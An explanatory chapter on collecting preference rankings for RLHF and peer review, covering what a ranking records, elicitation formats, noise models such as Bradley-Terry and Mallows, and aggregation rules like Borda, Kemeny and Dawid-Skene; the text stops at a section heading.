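# Collecting preference rankings from raters who may be noisy or strategic

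## What a preference ranking records when there is no correct answer

A preference ranking is a rater's judgement of how a set of items should be ordered from best to worst. People collect rankings to answer comparative questions that have no answer key, such as which papers a conference should accept, which of two chatbots users like more, or which of four answers a language model should have given. The rater may be a person or a language model, in which case it is called an AI judge. Because nobody can mark a rater's ordering right or wrong, every use of the data depends on some assumption about what produced the ordering.

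The main use of preference rankings in AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's comparisons of its outputs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. About 40 contractors first write good answers to sample prompts, and the developers train the model to imitate them. The model then produces between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a contractor ranks each set from best to worst. The developers split each ranking into pairwise comparisons and use them to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers so that the difference between two scores gives the log odds that a rater would prefer one answer to the other. In the last stage, the language model writes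 answers and the reward model scores them, without a rater. The training algorithm adjusts the language model to get higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (revised September 2026), says people are asked to compare answers rather than write them because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey for statisticians with the same title, add that tone, politeness and creativity have no single correct response for a model to copy. The preferred answer only has to be better than the others on the screen, as Lambert points out, and all of them may be wrong.

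RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Where a program can check the result, as in much of mathematics, developers also reward correct results directly. They still use preference data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 mentions workers from data platforms who help improve its models through "preference selection", and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the training material. According to Lambert, it is unknown how much of the preference data behind current models comes from people and how much from AI judges.

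Conference review has a similar structure. A programme committee ranks submissions, but its members see each paper's quality only imperfectly. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* that there is often no objective truth against which to verify the members' reports. Another case is the public leaderboard Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare two models' answers side by side and vote for the better one. Arena ranks the models by the accumulated votes.

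### Measuring how far apart two rankings are

A ranking of K items contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four answers give six and nine answers give 36. The Kendall tau distance between two rankings is the number of pairs that they put in opposite order. Chen and colleagues write it as

d(r, r′) = ½ Σ (1 − s_ij)

where the sum runs over all pairs of items i and j, and s_ij is +1 if the rankings r and r′ agree on which of the two is better and −1 if they disagree. A pair in agreement adds nothing and a pair in conflict adds one.

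Of the six pairs (AB, AC, AD, BC, BD, CD), the rankings A, B, C, D and B, A, C, D differ only on AB, so the distance between them is 1 out of a possible 6. The ranking D, A, B, C is at distance 3 from A, B, C, D because D has moved ahead of three other items. One bad misjudgement of D therefore produces three wrong comparisons, and comparisons from one ranking are not independent evidence. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their comparisons together as if each were a separate observation, the reward model overfitted (it learned the particular examples at the expense of the general pattern) after a single pass through the data. Keeping all the comparisons from each prompt together fixed the problem.

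The distance counts a swap at the bottom of the list as heavily as a swap at the top. For a conference that accepts only the best few papers, swaps at the top may matter much more.

### Three meanings of "the true ordering"

Suppose five raters sincerely rank four answers. Three rank them A, B, C, D, and two rank them B, A, C, D. All five agree on five of the six pairs, and they split three to two over A and B. How much error these rankings contain depends on what "true ordering" means, and writers on the subject use that phrase, or similar ones, for three different things.

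One way to read a preference ranking is as an imperfect record of a hidden quality order. On this view, some answers are better than others regardless of anyone's opinion, and raters make errors in judging them. The idea goes back to Condorcet in 1785. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) describes his model, in which voters have a fixed probability of ranking any pair correctly. For example, three of five raters might rank four answers A, B, C, D while the other two rank them B, A, C, D. If the hidden order is A, B, C, D, two raters have each got one pair wrong. That makes two errors in 30 comparisons, a flip rate (the share of comparisons that go against a stated reference ordering) of just under 7%. If the hidden order is B, A, C, D, the other three have each got one pair wrong, and the flip rate is 10%. Choosing between the two orders requires a model of how raters err, such as Condorcet's.

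The phrase can also mean the ordering that best represents a population. In *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2012) contrast the hidden-quality view of voting with this one, in which voters' preferences are idiosyncratic, no hidden quality underlies them, and the purpose of a vote is to find a good compromise. On this view, none of the five raters has made a mistake. Errors arise when the five are a poor sample of the population, or when the rule that combines their rankings serves the population badly.

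Rater error and real differences in preference can produce exactly the same data. Suppose 60% of users prefer A to B and 40% prefer B to A. A random panel of five will have a majority for B about 32% of the time. The figure is the same if A is simply better and each rater independently misjudges the pair with probability 40%. With 101 raters, it falls to about 2% in both cases. About 40 of them will typically still vote for B, and the votes alone can't establish whether those raters made mistakes or have preferences that a single ordering would overrule.

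For this reason, Liu and colleagues argue that the central statistical problem in RLHF is deciding what to estimate: an average over everyone, the preference of a subgroup, each person's own preference, or some aggregate that is robust to bad data. If the two raters who put B first are the only panel members under 25, a majority rule returns A, B, C, D for everyone, while a separate model for the under-25s would return B, A, C, D. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites findings that majority voting over annotations can under-represent social groups, and work that treats the choice of how to combine preferences as a moral one.

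The remaining meaning is one rater's sincere ordering, and here there are as many true orderings as raters. This meaning requires us to distinguish the signal, which is what a rater privately perceives about the items, from the report, which is the ordering the rater submits. A signal can contain much more detail than a report. For example, a reviewer may have two pages of notes on each paper and hand in only a list. The report is truthful if it is the ordering that the signal implies. By that standard the five rankings contain no error, since we assume the raters are sincere. Suppose, though, that one of the two raters who favour B submits B, C, D, A in order to push A down. This report lies at Kendall tau distance 2 from the rater's own ordering. Whether it helps the rater depends on how the rankings are combined.

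A dishonest ranking can be more accurate than an honest one. Suppose the hidden quality order is A, B, C, D, and a rater who perceives B, A, C, D reports A, B, C, D to fit in with the majority. The report misrepresents what the rater perceived but matches the quality order. In this case, a payment scheme that secured honest reports would make the data slightly worse as a measure of quality.

What a ranking means depends on the task, and in RLHF it can change from one prompt to the next. Rankings in conference review are usually interpreted as estimates of a paper's hidden quality, and rankings on a leaderboard as a summary of what a population of users prefers. In an example Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback, a user asks who the president of South Africa is and prefers the answer naming Cyril Ramaphosa to the one naming Jacob Zuma. That preference has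 a factual basis. In Lambert's example, someone panicking about a presentation gets either a blunt answer or a warm one, and it is hard to see what fact would make one of them correct.

### When the sincere ordering is missing or moves

A sincere ranking depends on the question the rater is answering. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when ranking answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. An honest contractor could rank the same answers differently under the two instructions. A contractor may also prefer a blunt answer but rank a warm one first because the guidelines ask for warmth. That ranking is truthful if the question was which answer better meets the guidelines, but not if it was which answer the contractor prefers. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional raters follow their instructions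 or their own values.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of survey research to argue that raters often have no preference ordering to report. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave essentially random answers, because they had no opinion and made one up when asked. In other cases people form a preference on the spot from whatever seems relevant, so they choose one option over another and then give the rejected option a higher score. Raters may also interpret the criterion differently. "Helpful" may mean informative to one, comforting to another and practical to a third, and each can apply their own interpretation consistently.

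Ghafouri and colleagues concede that many comparisons, especially between a clearly good and a clearly bad answer, probably reflect stable preferences. They question whether judgements about harm, political neutrality or emotional support do. On the five-rater panel, this doubt would apply to the pair A and B, but not to C and D.

### Four sources of error that leave the same trace

Even where a true ordering exists in one of these senses, a rater's report can differ from it for at least four reasons. The first is chance error, as when two answers are so close that the judgement could go either way, or the rater misreads a line. The second is systematic bias, which pushes many judgements in the same direction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists a liking for long answers and for fluent but wrong ones, and a drift in the same annotators' standards over time. Lambert adds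 that raters give undue weight to an answer's opening words and like being agreed with. The third is low effort, where the rater did not look properly and so has hardly any signal to report. The fourth is deliberate misreporting, where the rater has a signal but knowingly reports something else to gain by it.

The cause is rarely visible in the data. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* calls the general difficulty the inversion problem, in which behaviour does not reveal preference because habit, fatigue, context or strategy also affects it. It gives the example of studies in which doctors' prescribing changes over the day as they tire. A system that learned from those prescriptions would treat the effects of fatigue as medical judgement.

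Suppose 40% of a large group of reports put B above A. At least five explanations fit this figure, and each predicts how often a rater will give the same answer when asked again.

| Why 40% of reports put B above A | Same answer on a second asking |
|---|---|
| Every rater misjudges the pair 40% of the time, independently | 52% |
| 80% of raters pick at random; the rest read carefully and pick A | 60% |
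| 40% of raters favour long answers, and B is longer | 100% |
| 40% of raters prefer A but report B to help B win | 100% |
| 40% of raters sincerely prefer B | 100% |

A single round of questions cannot distinguish these explanations. A second round separates unstable raters from stable ones, although distinguishing 52% from 60% takes many repeats. Separating the three stable explanations requires another change, such as padding A to the length of B or removing whatever the rater stood to gain. Low-effort raters can also look stable, since someone who always clicks the answer on the left will repeat every choice until somebody swaps the sides.

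Hiring more raters, the usual remedy, corrects only some of these errors. Independent slips and random clicks cancel out, so a large enough panel will put A first. But with a shared bias, such as 60% of raters favouring the longer answer, a larger panel is more likely to produce the wrong majority.

The rate of agreement between raters also doesn't show whether they disagree because of error or taste. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. This would happen if every comparison had a right answer and each rater independently missed it about 16% of the time. It would also happen if raters never erred, all agreed on 45% of the pairs, and divided evenly by taste on the other 55%. Using more raters per pair would help in the first case but not in the second, because the population really is divided on those pairs.

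Filtering out inconsistent raters is a common-sense response, and Ghafouri and colleagues tested its effects on existing datasets of human ratings. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The raters who remain are not necessarily closer to any of the three true orderings, because a consistency filter keeps everyone in the last three rows of the table, including the rater who misreports the same way every time.

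## Ways of asking for an ordering

A team that wants to know how a rater would order nine answers can ask for the whole ranking, ask for part of it, or ask many smaller questions. The choice affects the cost and which parts of the rater's opinion go unrecorded.

### One pair at a time

RLHF projects typically ask raters to compare pairs of answers, according to Liu and colleagues. The rater sees a prompt with two answers side by side and picks one. Zhou and Biyik (2026) note in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* that each comparison carries at most one bit of information.

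Recent pipelines differ in what raters can record besides a preference. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 annotators compared pairs of long AI-written research reports. They had to choose one report from each pair and write a short reason. Without a tie option, a rater who sees no difference has to guess, and the guess looks like any other preference in the data.

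*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) uses a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The "slightly better" choices were so inconsistent that the developers tested models only on the "much better" ones. *The urban right to AI* (2026) describes a slider from −1 to +1, which 18 people used for 42,235 comparisons of images. Judging all six criteria at once tired people, so each comparison showed three.

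*Users as Annotators* (2025) studies a cheaper alternative to paid raters, in which a chat product shows its users two responses and records which one they click.

A rater who compares items in separate pairs can also be intransitive, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Someone choosing at random without ties would do this in a quarter of triples, but real raters do it much less. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had experts compare Chinese paintings and found intransitive choices in 0.1% to 4.5% of triples, depending on the expert. In *Consensus and fragmentation in academic publication preferences* (2026), about 3% of academics' choices between publication venues conflicted with the ranking an algorithm inferred for them, though some of those conflicts may come from the algorithm.

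### Full and partial rankings

For InstructGPT (2022), contractors ranked whole sets of answers. They first scored each answer separately from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. They then sorted all the answers into ranks. The instructions encouraged ties between answers of similar quality, but Ouyang and colleagues dropped tied pairs before training the reward model.

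In a ranking of nine answers without ties, the eight comparisons between neighbours determine the other 28. There are 9! = 362,880 possible rankings, so one ranking carries at most log₂(362,880) ≈ 18.5 bits, about half of what 36 unrelated choices could carry. Ouyang and colleagues average the training loss over the pairs from each prompt:

loss = −[2 / (K(K−1))] Σ log σ(r(w) − r(l))

Here w is the preferred answer in a pair, l is the other one, r is the reward model's score, and σ converts the score difference into a probability. A ranking of nine answers contains six times as many comparisons as a ranking of four, but the averaging gives both prompts the same weight. Processing a prompt's pairs together saves computation, because the reward model scores each answer once rather than once for every pair it appears in.

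A team that only needs the best few items can ask for less. The table shows what several formats give for nine answers.

| What the rater does with nine answers | Comparisons obtained | What the rater cannot record |
|---|---|---|
| Judges one pair | 1 | Anything about the other seven answers |
| Judges every pair separately | 36 | Strength of preference, unless the scale is graded |
| Ranks all nine without ties | 36 | Ties, strength, intransitive choices |
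| Picks the top three as a set | 18 | Order within the three or among the other six |
| Sorts them into three tiers of three | 27 | Order within a tier |
| Picks the best and the worst | 15 | Order among the other seven |
| Rates each from 1 to 7 | 34 at most | Order among equal ratings, intransitive choices |

Choosing a top set of k answers out of n gives k(n−k) comparisons, since every chosen answer beats every unchosen one. Picking the best and the worst gives 2n−3. With four answers, those two decisions give five of the six comparisons, leaving out only the order of the middle two. With nine answers, more than half of the comparisons are missing. Fixed set sizes can also force raters to make distinctions they don't believe in. Someone who finds four answers equally excellent still has to leave one out of the top three. Payments based on agreement between raters need separate rules for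 top sets and tiers.

### Ratings against comparisons

In a rating task, the rater sees and scores one answer at a time, and the team then sorts the answers by score. Nine answers need nine judgements instead of up to 36 pairwise comparisons. Some pipelines now use AI judges for this. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a language model scores each answer from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well it follows instructions, and the scores determine which of two answers counts as preferred.

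Ratings and direct comparisons often give different orderings. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both for the same set of answers, which were written by a small language model. People and an AI judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, rated answers from 1 to 7 and separately chose the better of two or called them equal. Bansal and colleagues then converted the ratings into choices, so that an answer rated 5 beats one rated 4. The two formats disagreed on 59.4% of 500 comparisons by people and on 58% of 42,000 by GPT-3.5-Turbo.

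Most of these disagreements were a tie in one format and a winner in the other. The winner reversed in 14.2% of the comparisons by people and 8.9% of those by GPT-3.5-Turbo. These percentages include ties, which can't be reversed. Among pairs where both formats produced a winner, the winner changed 34% of the time for people and 38% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. If the results of the two formats were unrelated, it would change 50% of the time.

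Some of this is ordinary inconsistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, which used a different task, participants failed to pick the same side about a third of the time even when the format stayed the same. The format probably matters too. In one case Bansal and colleagues examined, people comparing two answers liked one for being dense, while people rating it marked it down for the same reason.

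The choice of format can also affect which model looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers to each of 553 prompts. When people compared the chosen answers with those from a reference model, training on ratings raised the win rate by 5.3 percentage points and training on comparisons raised it by 11.2. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 5 and 4.3 points. Bansal and colleagues conclude that each evaluation format favours the model trained on the same format. The evidence that ratings favour the model trained on ratings is weak, because sampling error on 553 prompts is about two points and the 0.7-point difference could easily be chance.

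Zhao and colleagues controlled the comparison more tightly by having the same experts use both formats on the same items. Fifteen experts, five for each category of painting, rated 150 paintings from 1 to 5 on five qualities such as composition. After a two-day break, they compared pairs, with ties allowed. The experts agreed more when comparing. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. This may be partly because experts use a rating scale differently. Individual experts' average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their shares of extreme scores (1 or 5) from 10% to 81%.

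The extra agreement took about 108 expert-hours of comparisons, against about 7 hours for the ratings, even though each expert judged only 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in a category. One expert's comparisons took about seven hours and gave a ranking that correlated at 0.86 with the whole panel's. Ratings from three experts took under an hour and a half in total and correlated at 0.91 with the panel's ratings. This somewhat favors the ratings, because three members naturally resemble a panel of five more than one does, but it suggests that ratings may be a better use of limited expert time. The experts also always rated first, so they already knew the paintings when they compared them. A shared bias could account for some of the agreement.

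The difference in cost is smaller for AI judges. Bansal and colleagues paid $150 for 24,600 ratings and $600 for 46,500 comparisons. At those rates, rating five answers to a prompt costs about 3 cents, and making all ten comparisons between them costs about 13 cents. The team ran each comparison twice, with the answers swapped the second time, because their order can affect an AI judge's choice.

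### Choosing the questions in advance

Teams can't collect every comparison, so it matters which ones they ask for. In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) choose questions using a method from the statistical theory of experiments. They have a bank of questions with K answers each, and describe each answer by d numerical features. They assume that an answer's quality is a weighted sum of its features, with the same unknown weights for every question, so raters' responses to one question help order the answers to others.

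The method, called Dope, has four steps:

1. For each question i, subtract the features of every answer from those of every other answer, and collect the differences as the columns of a matrix Aᵢ.
2. Find the probabilities πᵢ of asking each question that maximise log det V, where V = Σ πᵢAᵢAᵢᵀ.
3. Draw questions at random with these probabilities, and have a rater rank all K answers each time.
4. Find the weights that make the observed rankings most likely, and use them to sort the answers to every question.

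The matrix V measures how much the planned questions would reveal about each combination of features. Suppose there are 100 questions with two answers each. In 99 of them the answers differ only in length, and in the last they differ only in accuracy, by the same amount. If a share p of the budget goes to the length questions, the determinant of V is p(1−p), which is largest when p is one half. Dope would therefore give half the budget to the single accuracy question. Picking questions uniformly would give that question 1% of the budget and leave the weight on accuracy uncertain.

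Mukherjee and colleagues prove that maximising log det V also minimises the largest uncertainty about any question in the bank. The design never needs more than d(d+1)/2 different questions, however large the bank is. They also bound the expected number of wrongly ordered pairs after n rankings:

expected errors ≤ Σ exp(−Δ²n / (CK⁴d) + d)

The sum runs over all pairs of answers within each question, Δ is the difference in quality between the two, and C is a constant. The bound shrinks exponentially as n grows, but slowly for answers of nearly equal quality. It also gets worse quickly as the lists get longer, although Mukherjee and colleagues say the dependence on K may be looser than necessary.

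Mukherjee and colleagues tested Dope on 2,000 questions with five answers each from Nectar, a public preference dataset. Dope needed 150 rankings to order the answers as accurately as the best rival method did with 500. On 2,000 questions with two answers each from an Anthropic dataset, it needed 300 where the rivals needed 1,000. All of these rankings came from simulated raters, who exactly followed a model fitted to each dataset, with fresh random errors each time. Dope relies on errors being independent, because it may ask the same question many times and average them out. Averaging would not remove a bias that the raters shared.

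### Choosing the next question, or the next rater

Dope sets the probability of asking each question before anyone replies, so a rater can't influence which questions come next. Active learning lacks this protection because it uses each reply to choose the next question.

Zhou and Biyik choose which pair to show the rater by information gain. They sample many reward models that fit the replies so far and use each to predict the rater's choice on a candidate pair. The gain is the uncertainty (entropy) of the average prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual predictions. Suppose one model gives A a 90% chance of winning and another gives it 10%. The average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each model's own prediction has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, so the gain is about 0.53 bits. If both models predict 50%, the gain is zero, because the rater's choice is uncertain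 but would not help distinguish the models. A simpler alternative is to pick the pair on which the models' predictions vary most.

Sampling many large neural networks is slow, so Zhou and Biyik track uncertainty over a much smaller set of parameters. On benchmark control tasks, their method needed no more comparisons than four existing methods and ran much faster. They did not test it on language models. *ActiveUltraFeedback* applies active selection to language-model answers, choosing which two answers to each prompt go to its AI judge.

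The same reasoning applies to raters. When either item in a pair is equally likely to rank higher, a rater who errs 10% of the time supplies about 0.53 bits of information per reply, and one who errs 40% of the time supplies about 0.03. The less reliable rater would have to give at least 19 independent replies to match one from the other.

In practice, a team has to estimate raters' reliability without an answer key. Ouyang and colleagues selected contractors partly by how often they agreed with the researchers, with a flexible cutoff of 75% agreement for comparisons and for flagging sensitive text. This test can exclude careless applicants, but it can also exclude careful ones whose preferences differ from the researchers'.

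### Response time as a sign of strength

A choice between two answers doesn't show how strongly the rater prefers one. People tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger, and *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses this to train reward models. Some people are quicker than others, so the method compares times only within groups, such as all the choices by one rater. It sorts each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give faster choices a larger difference in score between the preferred answer and the other one. If a rater takes 1.2 seconds over one pair and 2.3 over another, the first pair should have the larger difference, but the method makes no assumption about how much larger. It also adds an entry fixed at zero to the bottom of every list, which pushes the model to score the chosen answer above the other one. When a group contains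 only one choice, the method reduces to ordinary reward-model training.

In simulations where response times did reflect strength of preference, ResponseRank needed between 61% and 83% of the data to match ordinary training. Sorting by real response times performed poorly on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared language-model answers, with four judgements per pair. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the times were misleading because the workers also had to record the strength of their preference and justify it. Low effort could also make the times misleading, since a worker who skips the reading on some pairs will answer those fastest.

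Kaufmann and colleagues tried other signs of preference strength. Using the workers' own labels of "slight" or "clear" preference improved accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Using the agreement among the four workers improved it by 3.0 points, and matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. A team that currently collects one judgement per pair would have to pay for several to use this method. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of strength. If four raters all slightly prefer A, their complete agreement looks like a strong preference, while an even split between raters with strong preferences looks like a weak one.

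## Statistical models of noisy rankings

When raters disagree, an analyst can assume that they all perceive the same underlying order with random errors. Given a model of those errors, the analyst can estimate which order most probably produced the reports. Four such models are standard. They describe errors in perception, so an analyst who fits them to reports also assumes that raters report what they perceive.

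| Model | How the rater's signal arises | Probability | Noise parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thurstone | Each item has a quality q. The rater perceives q plus a normally distributed error and sorts by the result | P(A over B) = Φ((q_A − q_B) / (s√2)) | s, the standard deviation of the error |
| Bradley-Terry | The rater sees two items and favours each in proportion to its weight w | P(A over B) = w_A / (w_A + w_B) | γ, a power applied to all the weights (higher means less noise) |
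| Plackett-Luce | The rater picks the best item in proportion to the weights, then the best of the rest, and so on | Product over the picks of w(picked) / Σ w(remaining) | γ, as in Bradley-Terry |
| Mallows | The rater perceives a whole ranking, and rankings further from a reference order are less likely | P(ranking) ∝ exp(−d / η) | η (higher means more noise) |

### How the four models differ

In Thurstone's formula, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the √2 appears because a comparison involves two errors. The rater prefers A to B 76% of the time if A is better by one standard deviation of the error, and 92% of the time if A is better by two. Chen and colleagues let this standard deviation, s, vary between raters, so a careful rater can make smaller errors than a hurried one.

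The Bradley-Terry model covers only pairs. If each item's weight is written as e^r, the probability that a rater prefers A to B is σ(r_A − r_B), the form that reward models use. The score difference can also be multiplied by a factor γ, which the usual version sets to 1 for every rater. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, give each AI judge its own γ. A judge with γ near zero chooses almost at random, while a judge with a high γ usually picks the better item even when the two are close.

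Plackett-Luce extends the same idea to full rankings. Suppose A, B, C and D have weights 4, 3, 2 and 1. A beats B with probability 4/7, or about 57%. To rank all four, the rater picks A first with probability 4/10, then B from the remaining three with probability 3/6, then C from the last two with probability 2/3. The full order A, B, C, D has probability 4/10 × 3/6 × 2/3 = 2/15, or about 13%. This is the most likely order, but the rater will produce a different one about 87% of the time. For a less noisy rater with γ = 2, the weights become 16, 9, 4 and 1, and the probability of A, B, C, D roughly doubles, to 27%. Chen and colleagues point out that Plackett-Luce rankings also arise from Thurstone's procedure if the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, instead of a normal one.

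In the Mallows model, d is the Kendall tau distance between the rater's ranking and the reference order. *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (2012) describes an equivalent procedure, in which the rater judges every pair separately, gets each one right with probability p, and starts again if the judgements contain a cycle. With four items and p = 2/3 (η ≈ 1.44), 57% of attempts contain a cycle, and 20% of the finished rankings match the reference order. The finished rankings order neighbouring items correctly two-thirds of the time, but they order the first and last items correctly 84% of the time, because discarding the cycles removes many of the mistakes about distant items.

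The choice of model affects which errors look plausible. The rankings B, A, C, D and A, B, D, C each differ from A, B, C, D on one pair, so Mallows gives them the same probability. With the weights above, Plackett-Luce gives them probabilities of 11.4% and 6.7%. Swapping C and D is the less likely error because C has twice the weight of D, while A has only a third more weight than B.

The Mallows model also makes large misplacements very rare. A bound in *Sorting from Noisy Information* (2009) implies that, at the noise level above, an item has less than a 0.4% chance of being ranked ten or more places from its true position, however long the list. But according to *Who is in Your Top Three?* (2019), votes in practice do not look like samples from a Mallows model with low noise.

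### Recovering an order from many reports

Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the order, or the scores, that would have made the observed reports most probable. Under the Mallows model, the probability of several independent rankings is proportional to the product of terms exp(−d/η), which equals exp(−total distance/η). The best estimate is therefore the order with the smallest total Kendall tau distance to the reports, known as the Kemeny ranking. Conitzer and Sandholm credit Peyton Young with showing in 1995 that this rule solves Condorcet's problem for any number of items. If raters have different, known noise levels, the analyst divides each rater's distance by that rater's η before adding.

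Two simpler rules require only counting. A Borda count gives an item one point for each item a rater ranks below it, so the top item of four gets 3 points from that rater and the bottom item gets none. The Copeland rule decides each pair by majority vote, then ranks the items by how many pairs they win.

The rules can produce different results. Suppose three of five raters rank four answers A, B, C, D, one ranks them B, A, C, D, and one sincerely ranks them B, C, D, A.

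| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | Points: B 12, A 11, C 6, D 1 | B, A, C, D |
| Copeland | Pairs won: A 3, B 2, C 1, D 0 | A, B, C, D |
| Kemeny | Total distance: 4 for A, B, C, D and 5 for B, A, C, D | A, B, C, D |

A beats B by three votes to two, but the last rater puts two other answers between B and A, which the Borda count treats as a stronger preference for B. Raters can therefore gain by misreporting their rankings.

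Conitzer and Sandholm asked which voting rules are maximum likelihood estimates for some pattern of errors, assuming that raters' errors are independent and identically distributed. The Borda count is one such rule. For example, it gives the maximum likelihood estimate of the best of four items if raters put that item first, second, third and fourth with probabilities in the ratio 8:4:2:1. The Copeland rule doesn't match any such pattern. Conitzer and Sandholm constructed two sets of votes that each produce the Copeland ranking A, B, C, D, E, but produce B, A, C, D, E when combined. A maximum likelihood estimate can't do this, because an order that best explains each set separately also best explains the two together. This counts against using Copeland to find a hidden quality order, but matters less if the aim is to summarise a population whose preferences really differ.

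With only two items, all three rules reduce to majority vote. With more items, Kemeny and Copeland agree whenever the pairwise majorities form a single order. Given enough reports, the Borda count also agrees if the raters' signals follow one of the four models with a shared order, because a better item then has a higher chance of beating any given rival. For the Mallows model, *Who is in Your Top Three?* notes that different voting methods eventually reach the same result and differ only in how quickly. With few reports, a single odd one can greatly affect the result. *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (2021) states that one outlying vote can badly corrupt a maximum likelihood estimate.

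### Estimating each rater's reliability

Borda, Copeland and the basic Kemeny rule give every rater the same weight. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate raters' reliability and the correct answers at the same time, without an answer key. For preference data, each pair is a question with two possible answers. The method works as follows:

1. Make a first guess at the correct answer to each question, for example by majority vote.
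2. For each rater, estimate how often they give each answer when a particular answer is correct. These rates form the rater's confusion matrix.
3. Recalculate the probability of each possible answer, using how common it is overall and how likely each rater was to respond as they did if it were correct.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Suppose the method estimates that one rater is right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time. The first picks A and the other two pick B. If A and B were beforehand equally likely to be better, the odds in favour of A are 9 × (2/3)² = 4 to 1, so the method ranks A above B even though most of the raters picked B.

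The method can infer these accuracies because reliable raters agree with others more often. If the three raters err independently, and equally often in both directions, the first will agree with each of the others on 58% of pairs, and the other two will agree with each other on 52%. These rates fit only accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, or the mirror image of 10%, 40% and 40%. To choose between them, the analyst has to assume that raters are right more often than wrong. With two raters there is only one agreement rate, which can't determine two accuracies. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), which applied the method to two AI classifiers, used 400 human-labelled examples to anchor the estimates.

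The method can fail badly when errors are not independent. Suppose two AI judges always give the same verdict because they share the same biases, and are right 60% of the time, while a person judging independently is right 80% of the time. The person then agrees with each judge on 56% of pairs. The three agreement rates (100%, 56% and 56%) fit perfectly if the judges are always right and the person is right 56% of the time, so the method would wrongly rate the judges as more accurate than the person. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) mentions newer methods that model correlations between judges. It also finds that when trusted labels are scarce, using them to calibrate the whole panel is usually better than using them to select the most accurate judges.

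Dawid-Skene estimation also treats every pair as equally hard, although close pairs produce more errors. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compares it with GLAD, which gives each question a difficulty and each rater a single level of ability. GLAD has fewer parameters but assumes that raters err equally often in both directions. Such models don't always change the labels much. When *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) applied Dawid-Skene to people's pairwise judgements of texts, the labels agreed fairly closely with a majority vote.

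Since both methods decide each pair separately, their results can form a cycle. Xu and colleagues avoid this by estimating the item scores and each judge's γ together. In simulations, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time. Intervals from the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, which treats all judges alike, contained it less often as the data grew, because they narrowed around biased estimates. The simulated judges followed Xu and colleagues' model, so the result shows how ignoring differences in γ affects the intervals where those differences exist. Xu and colleagues also report better agreement with human preferences on several public benchmarks.

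### When there is no single order to recover

Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Every rater is consistent, but the majorities form a cycle. No set of scores can reproduce these majorities, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. The Borda and Copeland rules both return a three-way tie, and three different rankings tie for best under the Kemeny rule. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a result that even with three raters, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows.

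Cycles can help diagnose why raters disagree. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences among AI-generated graphics, compares the number of cycles with the number expected from random rankings. There should be fewer cycles than expected if the designers share a weak common order, and more if they belong to factions with unrelated tastes. The average agreement between raters can't distinguish these cases, because it can be similar in both.

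Two directly opposed groups of raters would pass this check. Suppose 60% of raters rank four answers A, B, C, D and 40% rank them D, C, B, A. The majority preferences form no cycle, and the Borda, Copeland and Kemeny rules all return A, B, C, D. A Mallows model fitted to these rankings has the same reference order and treats the minority's rankings as errors. At the best-fitting noise level, it predicts that 9% of raters will submit A, B, C, D and under 2% will submit D, C, B, A. The model therefore greatly underestimates the size of both groups and implies that raters are very noisy, even though they are perfectly consistent.

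### The voting rule inside a reward model

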